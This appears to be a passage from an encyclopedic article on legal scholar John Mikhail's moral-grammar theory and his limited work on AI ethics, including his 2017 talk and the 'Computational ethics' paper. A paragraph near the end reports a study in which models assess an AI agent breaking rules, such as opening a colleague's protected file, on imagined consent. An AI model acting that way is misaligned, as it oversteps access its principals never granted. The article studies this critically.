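The Fourteenth Amendment grants citizenship to people born in the United States and "subject to the jurisdiction thereof". In *Wong Kim Ark* (1898), the Court held that a man born in San Francisco to Chinese parents was a citizen. The Court mentioned several times in its opinion that his parents had a permanent domicile, or settled home, in the United States. The government argued that this fact was essential, and that children whose parents had no lawful domicile there were not fully subject to American jurisdiction.

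The Court rejected this argument on June 30, 2026. According to the official summary in Supreme Court Report's *Trump v. Barbara* (2026), the Court reasoned that under English common law, a child born on the sovereign's territory was a subject, however brief the parents' stay. The exceptions were narrow, chiefly for the children of foreign ministers and for births in places outside the sovereign's control. American states kept the rule after independence. The Court departed from it in *Dred Scott* (1857), which held that descendants of slaves could not be citizens, and the Fourteenth Amendment restored it. The Court read "jurisdiction" in the amendment as a nation's power to govern people within its territory, which had long applied to private visitors.

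Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for the five justices who held the order unconstitutional. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed that the order was unlawful, but on the narrower ground that it violated a federal statute, according to JURIST's *Supreme Court upholds birthright citizenship, blocks Trump executive order in landmark ruling* (2026). Justices Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch dissented.

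### Law and moral psychology

Mikhail's constitutional arguments rest on drafting history, corporate law and the philosophy of language. He connects law to moral psychology elsewhere, mainly in his work on crimes and torts. In "Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence" (2009), he describes ordinary people as intuitive lawyers who unconsciously use concepts such as battery and intention when they judge an act.

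In another 2009 article, "Is the Prohibition of Homicide Universal?", he used comparative criminal law to argue that a ban on homicide is universal or nearly so. A moral grammar common to all humans would help explain this, but so would the practical reasons any society has to restrain killing. Legal codes are also not independent of one another, because colonial powers imposed their laws and new states copied existing ones. Stronger evidence for a shared moral grammar would be agreement among unrelated legal systems on finer points, such as how intention affects guilt or when self-defense excuses a killing.

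Mikhail has also written an essay on Oliver Wendell Holmes, the Supreme Court justice who described law as a prediction of what courts will do. It appears in a handbook of experimental jurisprudence, a field that uses methods such as surveys to study how people understand legal concepts. The essay also discusses legal realism, a movement influenced by Holmes that looked beyond formal rules to explain how judges decide cases. Holmes is an awkward predecessor for Mikhail's approach because he suggested that lawyers might think more clearly if they removed every morally loaded word from the law, whereas Mikhail uses the law's vocabulary to describe how people make moral judgments.

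## What he has said about machines that make decisions

Mikhail has said little in public about artificial intelligence. His main statement is a talk he gave at the University of Pennsylvania's law school in February 2017, and he later co-wrote a paper on ethics for AI systems with nineteen other people. He appears to have made no public statement of his own about large language models, AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems act in line with human values) or the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe.

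### The 2017 talk

Mikhail spoke at a workshop called "For the People, By the Robots? Democratic Governance in a Machine-Learning Era". It was the fifth of seven workshops in a project on government use of machine learning that the Penn Program on Regulation helped lead. In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in data instead of following rules a programmer has written. In his slides, which appear in the program's *Machine Learning and Human Cognition* (2017), Mikhail restates his view that moral judgment is an innate, unconscious computation.

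He took his framework from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision. Marr held that a full explanation of any system that processes information has three levels:

- computational theory, which says what the system computes and why;
- representation and algorithm, which says how the system encodes information and what steps it takes;
- hardware implementation, which says what physical parts carry out those steps.

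Marr's example was a cash register. At the first level it does addition, because that is the right way to combine prices. At the second level it might use decimal digits and carry the ones. At the third it might have gears or electronic circuits. Two registers can do the same arithmetic with different steps and different parts.

Mikhail quoted Marr's view that the top level is "critically important", even though the lower levels are easier to observe. The same passage includes a warning against inferring the brain's algorithms from neurological findings before knowing what information the brain has to represent. This helps explain why Mikhail had responded to Greene's brain-scanning experiment by asking what was in the dilemmas. Focusing on the top level also lets him compare brains with computers, since systems with different hardware can compute the same thing. But his own theory extends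 below the top level, because his structural descriptions are partly a claim about representation.

### Whether people are easier to understand than algorithms

Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, told the workshop that officials who rely on a learned algorithm may not know what factors it uses. She thought this "inscrutability" could compromise government transparency. According to The Regulatory Review's *Should Robots Make Law?*, Mikhail observed that human decisions can be just as inscrutable. Brains and computers both use rules to turn inputs into outputs, and both sets of rules can be hard to discover.

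His example was the trolley problem, and his slides included comments from participants who could not say why they had judged the bystander and footbridge cases differently. One wrote, "My reaction is intuitive and I realize not logically justifiable." Mikhail accepted that people and machines differ in some ways, but advised against drawing too sharp a distinction between them when judging whether governments should rely on AI. He hoped that a better understanding of both would eventually reduce the problem of transparency.

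This is a good answer to anyone who thinks opacity alone should rule out a machine, because the same standard would rule out judges and officials. But if Mikhail's theory is right, people share most of their hidden moral rules, so they can often predict one another's verdicts even when they can't state the rules. Nobody can assume that an algorithm trained on data shares these rules, and it may rely on patterns that no human would think relevant.

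David Robinson, co-founder of the technology policy consultancy Upturn, gave another reason not to insist on full transparency. He argued that people can check whether an automated process worked correctly without seeing its exact formula or all its data. For example, tax authorities keep some of their methods secret but can still prove that they applied the same rule to everyone. A rule applied consistently can still be unfair, and Robinson also warned that a program trained on records of past discrimination could repeat it. He added that software applies very specific rules to every situation, while the law often leaves room for judgment in individual cases, so automated decisions may be more rigid and less just.

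Nissenbaum also asked who is responsible when "it's the computer's fault". The public can hold an official accountable for a bad decision through the democratic process, but it is unclear how the public could hold a computer accountable. Robinson thought the prestige of numbers made this worse, because lawyers and policymakers often feel unqualified to question a technical system. Mikhail's comparison does not address the concern about accountability, because an official whose reasoning is a mystery can still lose an election or a job.

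### Two conjectures about the law

Mikhail also speculated about how courts might respond. Congress already lets agencies make rules, and he suggested first that courts might think Congress did not intend agencies to delegate that power further to machines. This is a question about how to read statutes, so Congress could settle it by expressly allowing such delegation. The answer does not depend on his views about implied powers.

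The second concerned discrimination claims under the Constitution's Equal Protection Clause, which require proof that the government had a discriminatory intent or unlawful purpose. This is hard to prove when a computer program made the decision using unknown variables. Mikhail thought courts might come to accept claims based on discriminatory effect alone.

Such a change would remove from this area of law a distinction that is central to his moral psychology. His slides list equal protection among ten legal topics, including torture, negligence and the laws of war, in which lawyers distinguish ends and means from side effects. The intent requirement draws this distinction by treating harm the government aimed at differently from harm it merely caused. A learned program may not have the kind of purpose the requirement refers to, but courts could keep the requirement by asking what the officials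 who chose or designed the program were trying to achieve.

### "Computational ethics"

Five years after the talk, *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine et al., 2022) proposed a way for research on human morality and research on ethical machines to inform each other. Edmond Awad and Sydney Levine were the lead authors. The other eighteen, including Mikhail, are listed alphabetically, so readers cannot tell which ideas he contributed or how far he agrees with all of them.

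The paper takes Marr's study of vision as its model. Marr tried to describe seeing precisely enough for an engineer to program it, and the paper proposes describing moral judgment with the same precision. Its method is a computational version of Rawls's reflective equilibrium. Researchers write moral principles as logic, mathematics or code, and survey experts and the public to measure their moral judgments. They then test the principles on cases. When a principle conflicts with people's judgments, they revise one or the other and test again.

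The paper's main example is an algorithm that matches kidney donors with compatible patients:

1. Researchers start with the principle that the algorithm should make as many matches as possible. Several sets of matches may reach the same maximum but give kidneys to different people, so the algorithm needs a way to choose among them.
2. They study which features of a patient, such as age or urgency, ordinary people think should count. Suppose that as a result they give priority to patients in better general health.
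3. They evaluate the algorithm with data about patients and find that it puts poorer people at a disadvantage, because poorer people tend to have more illnesses.
4. They adjust the algorithm to reduce this bias. The finding may also bring out a principle that people held without stating it, perhaps that the effects of poverty should not count against a patient. The researchers formalize that principle too, and evaluate the algorithm again.

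When a principle conflicts with the public's judgment, it is hard to decide which should give way. A German commission on self-driving cars, for example, ruled out using victims' ages to decide whom to save, but surveys found that people were typically willing to spare the young over the old. Awad and colleagues discuss programming machines with what the public would believe if it were free of ignorance and bias, but someone would then have to decide which beliefs are biased. Mikhail's theory has a similar difficulty when he discounts some moral judgments as mistakes.

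The paper acknowledges other limits. Researchers in the field come mostly from rich Western countries, and their preferred solutions may not suit everyone else. Some moral concepts may be impossible to formalize, and an emphasis on algorithms could lead people to neglect them. The practical steps for reaching equilibrium also "remain to be determined".

Several of the paper's ideas match Mikhail's earlier work. It cites *Elements of Moral Cognition* for both the computational approach and reflective equilibrium, and his 2009 article on moral grammar as an example of the relevant formal work. It also repeats the comparison from his 2017 talk, noting that nobody can read a mind's workings directly and that people's explanations of their own decisions are only sometimes accurate. Psychologists study hidden reasoning by changing one detail at a time, for example by sending employers résumés that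 are identical except for the applicant's gender. Researchers can test a hiring algorithm in the same way.

Other parts of the paper are less like Mikhail's work. It treats rules as one possible basis of moral judgment, alongside emotion, agreement and calculations of benefit, and does not argue that any rules are innate. Its purpose is to find out how machines should behave, whereas his theory of moral grammar mainly describes how people make moral judgments.

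### Later work on AI

Levine, who worked with Mikhail to test his structural descriptions, has since developed a theory in which rules are less fundamental. *Resource-rational contractualism*, by Levine, Chater and colleagues, starts from the idea that the best moral judgments are the ones rational people would agree to if they could bargain. Real bargaining takes too much time and effort, so people use shortcuts, such as imagining how a negotiation would go or following a rule that stands in for an earlier agreement.

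The authors use the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, as one standard for an ideal agreement. Suppose two people are dividing ten tokens, each worth $1 to the first person and $2 to the second. Giving all ten to the second person produces the largest total, $20, but the first would have no reason to agree. An even split, which gives them $5 and $10, has the highest product.

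The authors thank Mikhail for feedback and cite his book, but they give rules a different role. In his model a rule against battery helps determine the verdict, while in theirs people may set a rule aside if everyone affected would agree to an exception. The two views may be easier to combine than this difference suggests, because Mikhail's definition of battery already excludes contact the person would hypothetically consent to, and imagining a negotiation is one way to work out whether they would.

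*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) applied the theory to AI without citing Mikhail. The researchers gave four language models 240 stories in which an AI agent considers breaking a rule, for instance by opening a colleague's protected file when the colleague is unreachable. In half the stories, breaking the rule would benefit everyone involved. Models told to follow obvious rules used little computation but did badly on these stories. Models told to simulate a negotiation answered almost perfectly but used the most computation. When the models could choose between the two methods, they were highly accurate and used a moderate amount of computation.

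The near-perfect score is weak evidence that simulated negotiation leads to good moral decisions, because the researchers defined the correct answer as the one that achieved mutual benefit and told the models, in the negotiation prompt, to look for mutual benefit. An agent that acts on imagined consent could also be wrong about what the real person would accept.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 27 commentaries on the general theory. In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar objected that the theory neglects the standards of fairness people bring to a bargain. This omission matters most when the parties are unequal, because the Nash solution gives less to a person who would suffer more if talks failed. A commentary on AI alignment proposed a version centered on impartial deliberation, which could reduce the stronger party's advantage. Levine,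 Chater and colleagues used the comments to revise the theory in their reply, *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism*.

Barr's undergraduate thesis, *Building Morality* (2017), uses Mikhail's ideas more directly to address the danger that a highly capable AI could destroy humanity. Barr argued that fixed rules like Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics would fail, and proposed building into an AI the properties that let humans learn morality, based on Mikhail's account of the moral faculty. He described the proposal as purely theoretical. An AI could also judge acts exactly as people do and still not care about acting rightly, a problem that better engineering of the moral faculty might not solve.

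Recent tests of language models on moral dilemmas are only loosely connected to Mikhail. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites him in passing. Nine of the ten fairly small models it tested on 90 dilemmas put avoiding direct personal harm ahead of reducing total harm. This resembles the human reaction to the footbridge case, but it does not show whether the models' answers depend on someone being used as a means or on someone being harmed directly.

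An earlier study, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), did vary means and side effects separately. People, GPT-4 and Claude-2 all rated a harm as less permissible when it was a necessary means. But GPT-4 had trouble keeping means and side effects apart when the researchers used it to write the stories.

If a model can learn from text to answer the lever and footbridge cases differently, an innate moral grammar is not the only possible source of that pattern. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) attributes the difference in the models' answers to what they learned about human culture, possibly reinforced by safety training. But this does not show that children learn the distinction the same way. Language models train on far more words than any child hears, including many discussions of the trolley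 problem itself.
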